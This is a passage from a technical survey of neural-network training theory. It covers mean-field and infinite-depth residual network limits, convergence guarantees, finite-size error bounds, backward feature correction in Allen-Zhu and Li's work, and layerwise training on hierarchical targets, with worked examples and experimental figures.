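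For ReLU units, doubling both a and w multiplies a unit's contribution by four, and in general V(λθ) = λ²V(θ) for λ > 0. Differentiating in λ gives θ·∇V = 2V. Since each unit follows dθ/dt = −∇V(θ), its length obeys

d‖θ‖²/dt = −4V(θ).

A unit pointing in a direction where V is negative therefore grows, and longer units grow faster. If the starting distribution covers a whole sphere around the origin, units initially point in every direction. The flow can stretch and bend this sphere but cannot tear it, so units continue to point in every direction during training. In outline, if training converged to a distribution that was not optimal, V would stay negative in some direction and the units there would keep growing, contradicting convergence.

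The sigmoid needs a different initialization because a unit's contribution scales with its output weight a but not with its input weights w. The output weights all start at zero, and the input weights cover the whole space.

The theorem covers both the expected loss over a population and the loss on a training set. It guarantees that if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Chizat and Bach expect the flow to converge when it stays in a bounded region, but they could not prove this under interesting assumptions. Without regularisation, the flow may not stay bounded. On a single example with label 1, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f)) keeps falling as f grows, so it has no minimum. The ReLU's kink also prevents the gradient flow from being well defined. The result holds for a variant in which each weight θᵢ enters as θᵢ|θᵢ| and the output signs are fixed, under a regularity condition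 that is hard to check.

The theorem gives no bound on the width or the training time. Small experiments suggest that the width can be modest. With two-dimensional inputs and labels from a ReLU target network with 4 units, Chizat and Bach found that a network with 5 units failed, while networks with 10 and 100 units succeeded. On several synthetic problems, training all the weights needed only slightly more units than the target had. Training only the output weights on a fixed grid of units is a convex problem, but the number of units it needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

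Zixiang Chen and colleagues proved a similar result in 2025 for infinitely wide networks with any fixed number of layers, trained by SGD in a scaling that lets the features change. They again assume that training converges, and show that the point it converges to is a global minimum. Let hᵢ be the vector of last-layer features for example i, and rᵢ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on that example. At the point of convergence, the gradient of the output weights, Σᵢ rᵢhᵢ, is zero. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, every rᵢ must be zero, so the output is optimal on every example. The difficult part is showing that the features change substantially during training and stay linearly independent.

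### Depth as time

Residual networks also have a limit in depth. With branches scaled by 1/L, a block computes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + φ(xₗ, θₗ)/L,

where θₗ now stands for all the weights of block l. This is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, with a step of 1/L. As L grows, the activations follow

dx/ds = φ(x(s), θ(s)),

where the depth s runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. For the branch φ(x) = x, the equation multiplies its input by e, or about 2.718. A network with 10 blocks multiplies it by 2.594 and one with 100 blocks by 2.705, so ten times the depth cuts the error to about a tenth. As Peyré points out, this error of order 1/L requires the weights to vary smoothly from one block to the next.

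Backpropagation has a limit too. Let p(s) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at depth s. Each block multiplies it by the transpose of I + D_xφ/L, where D_xφ is the Jacobian of φ with respect to x. In the limit this becomes the adjoint equation

−dp/ds = (D_xφ)ᵀp,

which starts from the loss gradient at s = 1 and runs backwards. To see how it gives the gradient for the weights, change them by a small amount u(s). The activations then change by ξ(s), where ξ(0) = 0 and

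dξ/ds = D_xφ ξ + D_θφ u.

In the derivative of p·ξ, the two terms with D_xφ cancel and leave p·D_θφ u. Integrating this over depth gives the change in the loss, so the gradient at depth s is (D_θφ)ᵀp(s). In a finite network, each block's gradient is 1/L times this. To train networks of different depths at the same pace, Peyré multiplies the gradient step by L.

The two limits combine if each layer has its own distribution of units, ρₛ:

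dx/ds = ∫ φ(x(s), θ) dρₛ(θ),

where θ is once more the weights of a single unit. Here the loss is no longer convex in the distributions, because each layer's output passes through all the later nonlinear layers.

### Global minima in the combined limit

Yiping Lu and colleagues (2020) and Zhiyan Ding and colleagues (2021 and 2022) nevertheless proved results for the combined limit that resemble Chizat and Bach's. If every layer has infinitely many suitably distributed units and training converges, it converges to a global minimum.

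Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, went further and proved convergence itself, for starting points that meet certain conditions. Lu and colleagues had measured the distance between two networks in a way that allows units to move from one layer to another, which ordinary training never does. Barboni and colleagues instead used a distance that allows units to move only within their own layer. To see the difference, suppose that one network's layers alternate between having all their units at −1 and all at +1, while every layer of another network has half its units at each value. As the alternation gets finer, Lu and colleagues' distance between the networks shrinks to zero, because units only need to move to the next layer, whereas the layerwise distance stays at √2.

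The convergence proof uses a local PL inequality. Suppose that

‖∇F‖² ≥ cF

for every network within distance R of the start, so that c is twice the PL constant of the first section. If the initial loss F₀ is below cR²/4, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−ct), and the network converges to a global minimum without leaving the ball of radius R. The threshold comes from following the square root of the loss:

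d√F/dt = −‖∇F‖²/(2√F) ≤ −(√c/2)‖∇F‖.

Under gradient flow, ‖∇F‖ is the speed at which the network moves. Integrating this speed over time gives a total path length of at most 2√(F₀/c), which is less than R exactly when F₀ < cR²/4. With R = 1 and c = 0.01, for example, the initial loss must be below 0.0025.

The constant c depends on a kernel matrix for each layer, built from the derivatives of φ with respect to the weights, evaluated on the n examples. If the smallest eigenvalue of these matrices stays well above zero near initialisation, the inequality holds there. This requires the units to be sufficiently spread out, but a large finite number per layer is enough, so the theorem does not need infinite width. Farther from initialisation, the loss may still have saddles. Barboni and colleagues note that their model covers convolutional and attention layers but not normalisation.

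In 2022 Rama Cont, Alain Rossier and Renyuan Xu proved that gradient descent converges exponentially to a global minimum for deep residual networks that have smooth activations and keep a constant width as depth grows. Their theorem applies to finite networks and discrete steps, unlike the gradient-flow results for the infinite model.

Regularisation can also give a PL inequality. In *Genericity of Polyak-Lojasiewicz Inequalities for Entropic Mean-Field Neural ODEs*, Daudin and Delarue (2026) add to the loss a small multiple of the relative entropy between each layer's distribution of units and a fixed prior distribution. The regularised loss is still not convex and may have several global minima. However, they prove that for an open and dense set of data distributions it has exactly one global minimum, which is stable (roughly, the second derivatives there are not degenerate), and that it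 satisfies a PL inequality near that minimum. Every data distribution therefore has others arbitrarily close to it for which the result holds, and the result still holds after small enough changes to those distributions.

This inequality holds around the minimum, whereas the one used by Barboni and colleagues holds around the starting point. Training must therefore get close to the minimum before the inequality applies, and the theorem does not specify the required distance in terms of quantities that can be measured beforehand. Daudin and Delarue only sketch the proof that gradient descent started nearby stays nearby and converges exponentially. In their standard example, which uses tanh or logistic units, the prior's penalty on large weights must grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the weights. Ordinary weight decay is too weak because it is quadratic, and the ReLU is not smooth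 enough.

### Randomness that averages out over depth

The derivation of the differential equation assumes that weights vary smoothly with depth, but practical networks start with independent random weights in every layer. Ding and colleagues avoided this mismatch by initializing the weights of different layers to be correlated, and their result also requires a large width. The gap between their finite network and the limit is of order 1/L + 1/√m for depth L and width m.

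Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, showed that neither is necessary. The network is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (1/(Lm)) Σⱼ φ(xₗ, θⱼₗ),

with m units per block and independent random weights. Consider 20 successive blocks out of 1,000. The activations barely change over such a short stretch, so all 20m units act on almost the same input, and the average of their outputs is close to its expected value. Randomness therefore averages out across layers as well as within them. This works even with one unit per block.

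For smooth units and a fixed number of gradient descent steps, Chizat proves that with high probability the gap is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(Lm).

The 1/L term is the usual error of Euler's method, and the 1/√(Lm) term is the error of an average over Lm random samples. With 100 blocks of 100 units and all constants equal to one, the 1/√(Lm) term is 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the earlier bound.

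At initialisation this is a fairly standard calculation, but after one step the units are no longer independent, because they have all received gradients from the same network. The proof therefore pairs each unit with a hypothetical copy that starts with the same weights but follows the limiting dynamics. The copies remain independent of one another, so the law of large numbers still applies to them. Induction over the training steps then bounds the distance between each unit and its copy, along with the errors in the forward and backward passes. Probabilists call this technique propagation of chaos.

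Chizat compares the shape of the network to the settings of SGD, with 1/L corresponding to the step size and m to the batch size. For a fixed product Lm, making the network wider and shallower does not reduce the random error, but its units can be computed in parallel.

The most striking test used residual blocks with a single tanh unit. Chizat trained them with the squared loss on ten random input–output pairs in ten dimensions, and used a network with 1,000 blocks of 1,000 units as a stand-in for the limit. After 100 steps, when the stand-in had almost fitted the data, the error in the outputs across various depths and widths closely followed

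0.15/L + 0.22/√(Lm),

with the two coefficients adjusted by hand. For 100 blocks of one unit, this gives about 0.024. The units' input weights had moved by an ordinary distance, so the close agreement did not come from lazy training.

### How the branch scaling decides what blocks learn

Other theorists scale the branches by 1/√L. This also has a well-behaved limit, but the blocks learn differently. Let s be the factor in front of each branch and hold the width fixed. At the start, the contributions of the L blocks have random directions and add up to about s√L. Training can move the weights of all the blocks in a coordinated way, so if each moves by δ, the output changes by about sLδ. An ordinary change in the output then requires

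δ ≈ 1/(sL).

With s = 1/L, the weights of each block move by an amount that does not shrink with depth. With s = 1/√L, they move only 1/√L times as much, or a tenth as much in a network of 100 blocks. Because these changes shrink as depth grows, each block's output becomes a linear function of the change in its own weights. Chizat calls this the lazy ODE regime. It is milder than the lazy regime of very wide networks, because the output of the whole network still depends nonlinearly on the weights of the different blocks.

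Chizat also proves an error bound for branches scaled by α/(Lm) with a large α. The gap to a limit with linearised blocks is of order

1/α + 1/L + α/√(Lm),

so it vanishes if α grows, but more slowly than √(Lm). For fixed width, the 1/√L scaling corresponds to an α of order √L, just beyond this range. The random starting weights then leave noise that never averages out, and the first forward pass follows a stochastic differential equation.

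Linearisation changes nothing if a block computes Wσ(x), which is already linear in its only weight matrix W. In a block with two weight matrices, Vσ(Ux), it affects the inner matrix U. *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics* (December 2025) finds that under 1/√L scaling, feature learning collapses in the first internal layer of such blocks as the network gets deeper. Chizat's calculation points to the same problem. The activations σ(Ux) can change because U changes or because earlier blocks change x, and in the lazy ODE regime the change due to U vanishes. It persists only if the combined scale of the branch factor and the starting entries of V is at most of order √D/(Lm), where D is the embedding dimension (the number of entries in x).

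### When the embedding dimension grows too

In large practical networks, D is usually comparable to m, so a bound that treats D as a constant may be misleading. For blocks of the form Vσ(Ux) with this scaling, Chizat proves a gap of order 1/L + √(D/(Lm)), provided that D is at most of order m and that training clips certain terms in the gradient. Without the clipping, the proof would lose some control over rare large values at every gradient step. Even with clipping, errors may compound exponentially across the layers in very rare cases.

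Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, then let D grow as well. After a fixed number of steps, the gap between the finite network and its limit is with high probability at most of order

1/L + √(D/(Lm)) + 1/√D.

In this limit, the D entries of an activation vector behave like independent samples of a single random process, and the network's outputs are no longer random. The 1/√D term is the usual error of an average over D such samples. The gap for the activations is averaged over entries so that vectors of different lengths can be compared.

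Increasing D therefore helps in one term and hurts in another. If P is the number of parameters, which is proportional to LmD, the two terms are equal when D² = Lm. This gives D of order P^(1/3) and a gap of order

P^(−1/6),

as long as L is at least of order P^(1/6). Halving the gap takes 64 times as many parameters. Going from a million parameters to a trillion reduces it only tenfold.

Chaintron and colleagues tested the bound with tanh networks of 50 blocks, trained for 15 steps on ten random examples with five inputs and five outputs. They used a network with m = D = 2,000 to approximate the limit. The error in the last activation vector matched √(a² + b²), where a = 0.8√(D/(Lm)) and b = 2.5/√D, again with coefficients fitted by hand. With m = D = 500, this formula gives about 0.16. The smallest measured errors are less reliable because the network used to approximate the limit is itself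 about 0.1 away from it. For linear networks, they could compute the limit accurately, and the error also followed the predicted rate.

The outputs were closer to their limit than the theorem guarantees. Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that the middle term for the outputs is D/(Lm) rather than its square root, which would improve the rate to P^(−1/5). In the best shape, m and D would then grow as the square of L. Published large language models also tend to grow faster in width than in depth, although their designers had many other reasons for choosing those shapes.

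The theorem allows activations that grow linearly, such as smooth approximations of the ReLU, but does not cover normalisation. Its most serious limitation is the constant in front of the bound, which grows super-exponentially with both the number of training steps k and the number of examples n. Even if the constant were only e^(kn), it would be about 10⁶⁵ for the 15 steps and ten examples of the experiment, and the bound would need about 10³⁹¹ parameters to guarantee a gap below 1. The measured errors are far smaller than the bound, and the authors expect that a more careful proof would improve the dependence on n. In Chizat's bound, that dependence is only logarithmic for fixed D.

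### Tracking a limit and reaching a minimum

The theorems of Chizat and of Chaintron and colleagues fix the number of steps, k, and then let the network grow. They describe where a large network is after k steps, which may be far from a minimum, so they are not training guarantees in the sense used in the first section.

Peyré's example of a half-turn, in which all the layers share one complex weight z, shows how far apart the two things can be. As the number of layers grows, its loss approaches

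F(z) = ½|e^z + 1|²,

which is zero at z = ±πi. Starting from the identity, z = 0, gradient flow keeps z real and makes it more and more negative. The output p = e^z follows

dp/dt = −p²(p + 1).

The loss starts at 2 and is still about 0.51 after 100 units of time. It never falls below ½, while z drifts towards minus infinity. Over any fixed length of time, a deep enough finite network follows this path as closely as one likes, and it fails in the same way. Since z never converges, a theorem that assumes convergence would not apply here. (Nor do the results of Lu and Ding and their colleagues, for another reason: their layers contain a broad distribution of units, and these layers share a single weight.)

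A proof that the limit reaches a low loss helps with finite networks only if they track the limit for long enough. Suppose the limiting loss falls as F₀e^(−ct), and so reaches ε at time T = log(F₀/ε)/c. If the constant in the tracking bound grew as e^(BT) for some fixed B, it would equal (F₀/ε)^(B/c) at time T, and a network of size polynomial in 1/ε would be large enough. With a constant that grows super-exponentially in T, the required size is no longer polynomial.

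The available convergence theorem, from Barboni and colleagues, also requires a small initial loss, which the usual random weights centred on zero do not guarantee in Chizat's limit. With these weights, the branches cancel on average, so the residual blocks together compute the identity. The initial loss then depends only on the input and output layers, and making the network wider or deeper does not reduce it. Chizat's tanh networks started this way and still almost fitted their ten examples within 100 steps. The tracking theorem explains how closely they followed the limit, but not why the limit's final loss was low.

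## Training all layers together on composed functions

A deep network should have its clearest advantage over a kernel when the labels are themselves built up in levels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, proved such an advantage for a residual network whose hidden layers train together. Their target is

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)),

where F has k outputs, G takes those outputs as its input, and α is a small number. (From here on, F is part of the target and not the loss.) In image recognition, F might stand for what rough colours and shapes reveal about the label, and αG(F) for the finer distinctions that build on them.

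### Learning the simple part first

Leaving out biases, the network computes

out₁(x) = Aσ(Wx), out(x) = out₁(x) + Aσ(V out₁(x)),

where σ is the ReLU. A skip connection carries out₁ to the output, and the second hidden layer sees the input only through out₁. SGD updates W and V at every step, while A keeps its random starting values.

F makes up most of the label, so at first the errors mainly push W towards computing F. As out₁ approaches F, the second hidden layer gets the input it needs to learn αG. The step size for V is smaller than that for W by a factor of order α², so the second layer changes slowly.

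The resulting learning guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs of a fixed length. If the complexity of G is fixed, the mean squared error on new data falls to order α⁴. A network that learned F perfectly and ignored G would have an error of order α². With α = 0.1, these errors are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Reaching an error of δ takes about C²/δ² examples, where C measures the size and smoothness of F alone. Suppose F consists of two linear functions of d Gaussian inputs and G is a polynomial of degree 10. The theorem then requires about d examples, while earlier guarantees required about d¹⁰ because they treated G(F(x)) as one complicated function.

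The error stops at α⁴ because the second layer can cancel errors in the first. The second layer's contribution has size about α, so out₁ may differ from F by about α even when the total output is nearly right, and the proof does not establish a smaller difference. An error of α in the input to αG changes its output by about α², which gives a squared error of about α⁴.

The proof uses tools from the lazy regime. It keeps W and V close to their initial values and requires a width polynomial in the complexities and 1/α. But the network is not a linear model with fixed features, because V acts on out₁, which training changes from random noise into an approximation of F.

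### Why no kernel can match it

For the lower bound, Allen-Zhu and Li use inputs with d entries of ±1, up to scaling. F selects k of these entries, and every output of G is their product. The learner is not told which k entries F selects.

A kernel's prediction is a weighted sum of n similarities, so whatever the labels are, it lies in an n-dimensional space of functions. The C(d, k) possible products of k entries are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of their projections onto that space add up to at most n. If there are 1,000 times as many products as examples, the average product has at most 0.1% of its squared length in the space, so the kernel can represent almost none of it. Knowing F would not help much, because it adds at most d dimensions. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that for at least 99% of these targets, every kernel method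 has an error above α²/16.

For d = 1,000 and k = 5 there are about 8 trillion possible products, so 8 billion examples are not enough for any kernel. The residual network needs about d^1.8 examples to reach an error of α^3.9 when α = d^(−0.1), regardless of k. This comparison holds only for large d, because the theorem also requires α to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with k. The same counting argument applies to linear regression on any fixed list of features, unless the list is about as long as the number of possible products.

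In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the inputs had 30 entries of ±1. F multiplied them in pairs, giving 15 outputs, and each output of G was plus or minus the product of F's first four outputs. With α = 0.3, a model that learns F but nothing of G has an error of 15 × 0.3² = 1.35. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each method 500 examples when training all layers, or 1,000 when training only the hidden ones, and tuned its width, step size and weight decay. The three-layer residual network got below 1.35, but kernels and fully connected networks with two and three layers did not. The paper doesn't prove that fully connected networks do worse than the residual network.

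The order of learning probably matters because learning the simple part first leaves far fewer combinations to consider. G(F) is a product of eight inputs, and there are 5,852,925 ways to choose eight inputs from 30. There are only 435 pairs of inputs, and once the network knows the right 15 pairs, there are 1,365 ways to choose four of them. The simple part also has to be large enough for the network to learn it first. When Allen-Zhu and Li multiplied F by a factor β and lowered β to about α or less, learning the composite part became practically impossible.

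A year later, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) listed the weaknesses of this result in *Backward Feature Correction*. Two rounds of a kernel method would do as well. The first round learns F to within α, and the second fits the whole target using both the raw inputs and the first round's output. The labels also make the task easier because they nearly reveal F. In the experiment, each label is one of the pair products, plus or minus 0.3. If there is only one output, the theorem gives no separation from kernels.

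### Three-layer networks trained in stages

Later work studied targets whose labels reveal less about the intermediate function, but mostly did not train all layers together. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) studies single-output targets such as g(xᵀAx), where the quadratic form xᵀAx is unknown. The first layer keeps its random weights, the second layer takes one gradient step, and the output layer then trains on fresh examples.

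One step is enough because of what the random first layer does to the gradient. If K(x, x′) is the average similarity of x and x′ under the random features, the step makes the input to each unit in the second layer roughly proportional to

E_{x′}[K(x, x′) f(x′)],

where f is the target. This averaging shrinks the part of f that has degree j by a factor of about d^j. For d = 1,000, the quartic part of the target shrinks a million times more than the quadratic part, so what remains is approximately xᵀAx. The output layer then only has to learn g, a function of one variable. With an activation that has no constant or linear part, about d² examples are enough for any fixed degree of g, whereas guarantees for kernels and two-layer networks need a power of d that grows with the degree. Nichani and colleagues also prove that depth is necessary in one case. For a suitable A, their method learns ReLU(xᵀAx)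 from polynomially many examples, but no two-layer network can approximate it well without superpolynomial width or weights.

Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, replace the quadratic form with a polynomial p of degree r and let g have degree q. Their network first computes an estimate of p from random features, and a residual block then adds a function of that estimate. They use gradient descent to train the first part's output weights, then freeze those and train the second part's output weights the same way on new data. Their method needs about d^r examples, while a kernel needs about d^(rq). For d = 100, r = 2 and q = 3, d^r is 10⁴ and d^(rq) is 10¹².

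The first stage recovers p even though it is trained only on g(p(x)). If p is a sum of many independent pieces, its values are approximately Gaussian. Stein's lemma, which says that E[g(z)z] = E[g′(z)] for a standard Gaussian z, then implies that g(p) has a component equal to p times the average slope of g. A regression limited to degree r recovers this component. For g(z) = z², the average slope is zero, so the component vanishes. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a p made of about d pieces that depend on separate directions. Under these assumptions, the error tends to zero as d grows, and the composite part need not be small.

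Both stages of this method are linear regressions on random features, so it amounts to using a kernel twice. Together with the result of Nichani and colleagues, it shows that depth can reduce the number of training examples needed, but it doesn't show a benefit from training the layers together.

*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) goes beyond three layers. For every fixed depth, it proposes targets that it conjectures need a still deeper network. Each level is meant to reduce the number of dimensions that the next one has to search. Ren and colleagues describe the paper's guarantee for these deeper targets as partial and conditional. It covers only weak recovery, which means finding the hidden features better than chance.

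### Levels of squares

Allen-Zhu and Li's 2020 paper makes the main theoretical case for joint training. Its target network has L levels, each of which squares weighted sums of earlier levels' outputs, so level ℓ produces polynomials of degree 2^ℓ. The label is a single number, a weighted sum of the outputs of levels 2 through L, with weights α₂ = 1 > α₃ > … > α_L. The learner has the same structure but is wider, with at least one skip connection into each level above the second.

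The theorem guarantees that a variant of SGD learns these targets to any accuracy ε, using a number of examples and steps polynomial in d/ε. It covers Gaussian inputs and some mixtures of Gaussians. By contrast, any kernel method needs about d to a power of order 2^L just to reach an error of d^(−0.01). This exceeds every polynomial in d only if the depth L grows with d. But L must grow more slowly than log log d, because the outputs would otherwise become too large. This allows little depth in practice, since log log d is about 2 for d = 3,072, the input dimension of CIFAR-10, and only 5.4 for d = 10¹⁰⁰.

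Fitting the label at one level does not guarantee useful features for the next. For example,

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)²,

so a level could fit the left side with the two squares on the right. The next level might need x₁⁴ on its own, and no weighted sum of those two squares gives it. Extra width solves this problem. With many randomly initialised units, the level learns many different squares that still add up to the same function, and the next level can combine them as it needs. Width is usually in these proofs to make a layer easier to train, but here it supplies the layer above with a richer set of features.

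### How a higher level repairs a lower one

The other obstacle is that a lower level trained alone also fits traces of the higher levels. A small example shows the effect exactly. Take five inputs, each independently +1 or −1, and let

p = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₄x₅, y = p + α(p² − 3).

Multiplying out gives

p² − 3 = 2x₁x₃ + 2x₁x₂x₄x₅ + 2x₂x₃x₄x₅.

Let the first level compute any quadratic function q of the inputs, and let the second add a constant, a multiple of q and a multiple of q². Different products of inputs are uncorrelated, so the best quadratic fit to y simply keeps the quadratic terms:

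q = p + 2αx₁x₃.

The last term belongs to the second level, but the first level has absorbed it. With α = 0.1, the mean squared error at this point is 0.08.

Layerwise training now freezes q. The second level needs q² to produce the two products of four inputs, but q² also contains 2x₁x₃, which the first level has already supplied. Further training of the second level cannot reduce the error below 0.027.

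If the first level can still change, the error can go to zero. Suppose the second level adds αq², and the first level refits whatever that leaves unexplained. The second level supplies the x₁x₃ term, so the first level drops it. Over three refits, the error in q's coefficients falls from 0.2 to 0.04, 0.016 and 0.003, alternating between x₁x₃ and the pair x₁x₂, x₂x₃. Two refits multiply the error by about 8α², so these corrections converge only if α is below about 0.35. Gradient descent on both levels makes the two kinds of change at once and, for α = 0.1, reaches q = p.

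Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They prove that once the first ℓ levels have trained together, the squared error in the features of any level ℓ′ among them is at most of order

(α²_{ℓ+1} + ε²)/α²_{ℓ′},

where ε² is the remaining mean squared error. Adding a level replaces α_{ℓ+1} with the smaller α_{ℓ+2}, which improves the features of every level below. After the last level, only the ε² term is left. The bound holds along the path that SGD takes, and other networks with an equally small loss may have quite different features.

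The theorem therefore requires each level to contribute much less to the label than the one before, a condition Allen-Zhu and Li call the information gap. The gap ensures that a lower level trained alone is already nearly right and needs only a small correction. It is corrected mainly because the higher level removes its own share of the label from the error. In their view, most of this correction signal reaches the lower layers through the identity links of a residual network.

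### Experiments on CIFAR

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in a 34-layer residual network, five times wider than usual, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They trained the first ℓ convolutional layers alone, then froze all or some of them and trained the rest of the network. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| ℓ | First ℓ layers only | First ℓ frozen, rest trained | First ℓ − 8 frozen, rest trained | All layers trained |
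|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.5 | 72.7 | – | 79.6 |
| 9 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| 13 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| 17 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| 21 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 79.1 |

With 13 layers frozen, the remaining layers add almost nothing. Unfreezing the last eight of those 13 recovers about six of the seven lost points. In related experiments on moderately wide networks, accuracy stopped improving after about three layers when each layer trained alone.

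These results clearly show that freezing early layers hurts performance, but they are weaker evidence of why. A shallow network trained to classify images may discard information that a deeper one could have used, which would produce much the same results. The problem in the worked example is more specific: the lower level fits terms that belong to the higher one.

The evidence that the corrections are small is also weaker than it looks. The early layers' weights before and after joint training had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.97, but Allen-Zhu and Li added a penalty that kept the jointly trained weights close to the earlier ones. The high correlation shows that an accurate network exists near the earlier weights, though training without the penalty may well end up further away. The trained weights had an average correlation of at most 0.13 with their random starting values, which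 is hard to reconcile with the lazy regime.

They also checked two of the theorem's assumptions. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of the images correctly, and increasing the depth from 7 to 8 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which fits an information gap. Quadratic activations were also usable. A 16-layer residual network with activation z + 0.1z² and batch normalisation reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.3% for the ReLU version.

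### Distance from an ordinary residual network

The learner network in the theorem resembles a DenseNet, in which layers receive the outputs of several earlier layers. Every level contributes directly to the output, whereas an ordinary residual network computes its prediction from the last block. The learner has no convolutions or normalisation, and its quadratic activation is capped during training to keep values bounded.

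The algorithm is further from practice. Levels start training one after another, each once the loss falls below a set threshold, and earlier levels keep training. Every level has a wide weight matrix and a narrow copy of it, and penalties keep the two consistent. A matrix decomposition initialises each narrow copy, and small random noise helps SGD escape saddle points. A grid search finds the weights α_ℓ and the pattern of skip connections.

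Allen-Zhu and Li argue that these changes only simplify the proof. They run the decomposition once per level, and SGD does essentially all of the learning. In their experiments, adding layers in stages while continuing to train the earlier ones gave nearly the same accuracy as training all the layers from the start. This is good evidence that staging is harmless, but they did not prove the theorem for plain SGD with all levels active from the start.

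The information gap is harder to defend quantitatively. In the general form of the theorem, the second level's weight must exceed the third's by a factor of at least (log(d/ε))^(4c), where c ≥ 2 is a constant. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that factor is over 100 million, even if every other term in the bound equals 1. A third level that small could be left out without affecting an accuracy of 0.1. Wang and colleagues similarly object that the result requires the composite part to vanish as the dimension grows, while their own does not.

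Ren and colleagues object to the "highly specialized algorithm" and attribute the need for it to a property of the targets. Correction is necessary when the lower levels overfit to the higher ones. If the label gives each lower level a clean signal, training one layer at a time can be enough.

If the pairs in the worked example shared no inputs, as in p = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆, every term of p² − 3 would be a product of four inputs. The best quadratic fit to y would then be exactly p, and layerwise training would leave no error. The original example needs joint training only because the pairs x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ share an input.

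Allen-Zhu and Li did not prove that layerwise training fails on their target functions. Their lower bounds cover kernels, regression on fixed features and two-layer networks. For layerwise training, they offer examples, experiments and the statement that they know of no simpler algorithm that works.

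## Training deep networks one layer at a time

Layerwise training avoids the non-convexity that complicates most of the earlier proofs. Suppose a layer computes Wφ(z), where z is the output of the layers below, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and gradient descent changes only W. The layer's output is linear in W, so any loss that is convex in the output is also convex in W. A small penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² makes the loss strongly convex, and gradient descent then converges exponentially fast to the only minimum. In the three-weight example of the first section, training one layer means freezing two of the weights, which makes the loss a parabola in the third.

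Layerwise training turns a deep network into a sequence of such convex problems, one per layer. None of them has saddles or bad minima, whatever the width. Each layer gets the best weights for its own problem, but convexity does not ensure that the next layer can use its output, and layerwise training cannot repair a bad layer later (as in the five-input example of the previous section). Every theorem of this kind therefore relies on an assumption about the data.

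### Early results on images and circuits

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018), in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, assume that images are generated level by level. The label produces a small grid of classes such as sky or grass, each class produces a patch of lower-level classes such as edges or corners, and the last level produces pixels. Their algorithm reverses this process one level at a time. It groups similar patches into clusters, gives each cluster its own vector, and trains a two-layer linear network on these vectors to predict the label. It then discards the upper layer, uses the lower layer's output to represent the patches, and repeats.

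This works because gradient descent treats all patches of one class alike. In the analysis, the upper layer keeps its random starting weights, so each step changes a unit's response to a patch by an amount that depends only on the patch's class. This amount depends on the class through a map of where it tends to appear in images with each label. If two classes have different maps, some units' responses to them diverge, and the next round of clustering can separate them.

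The proof assumes that these maps are linearly independent and uses the population loss. Real photographs do not fit the model, but the algorithm still did reasonably well on CIFAR-10. Two rounds of the algorithm, followed by a small fully connected classifier, reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for an ordinarily trained convolutional network and 64.5% for one with random convolutions. None of the three used data augmentation or batch normalisation.

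A year later, *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studied labels that a tree of logic gates computes from ±1 inputs. Each gate reads two values and outputs one. The learner uses a small network for each gate and trains them level by level from the bottom, fitting each one to the final label. For independent inputs, the theorem guarantees zero loss after polynomially many steps if every gate that affects the label is sufficiently correlated with it.

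Parity shows how much depends on this correlation. Let the label y be the product of 5 relevant bits among 128. If the bits are fair coin flips, no single bit is correlated with y. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.6, its mean is 0.2, and

E[x₁y] = E[x₂]E[x₃]E[x₄]E[x₅] = 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

This is small but detectable. Once the first level has learned the product x₁x₂, its correlation with y is 0.2³ = 0.008, so each level makes the next one easier to learn. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained ordinary two-layer networks with these numbers, and the networks learned the biased problem perfectly but failed completely on the fair one.

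Experimental results on layerwise training are mixed. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz cite experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues in which layerwise training was competitive with joint training, even on ImageNet. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-100, however, freezing early layers clearly reduced accuracy.

### A hierarchy of labels

Two papers from January 2026 prove learning guarantees for much deeper networks trained one layer at a time. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) assumes that every training example has many labels, ranging from very simple to complex. For a photograph, these might include "this pixel is red", "curved line" and "leaf", in order of increasing complexity.

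Each label is +1 or −1, and the labels form a hierarchy with r levels. Each first-level label is a polynomial threshold function of the input, which is the sign of a polynomial of some fixed degree K. Labels at every later level are functions of the same kind, applied to labels from lower levels. The learner's input does not specify which labels belong to which level.

Take a label that is +1 only when two simpler labels a and b are both +1. The polynomial

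(a + b + ab − 1)/2

gives exactly this label when a and b are ±1. But a network works with estimates of a and b. If both estimates are 0.9, the polynomial gives 0.81, which has the right sign. If both are 0.3, it gives −0.16, which has the wrong sign even though both estimates have the right one. Correct signs at one level are therefore not enough for learning the next, and the network has to become more confident first.

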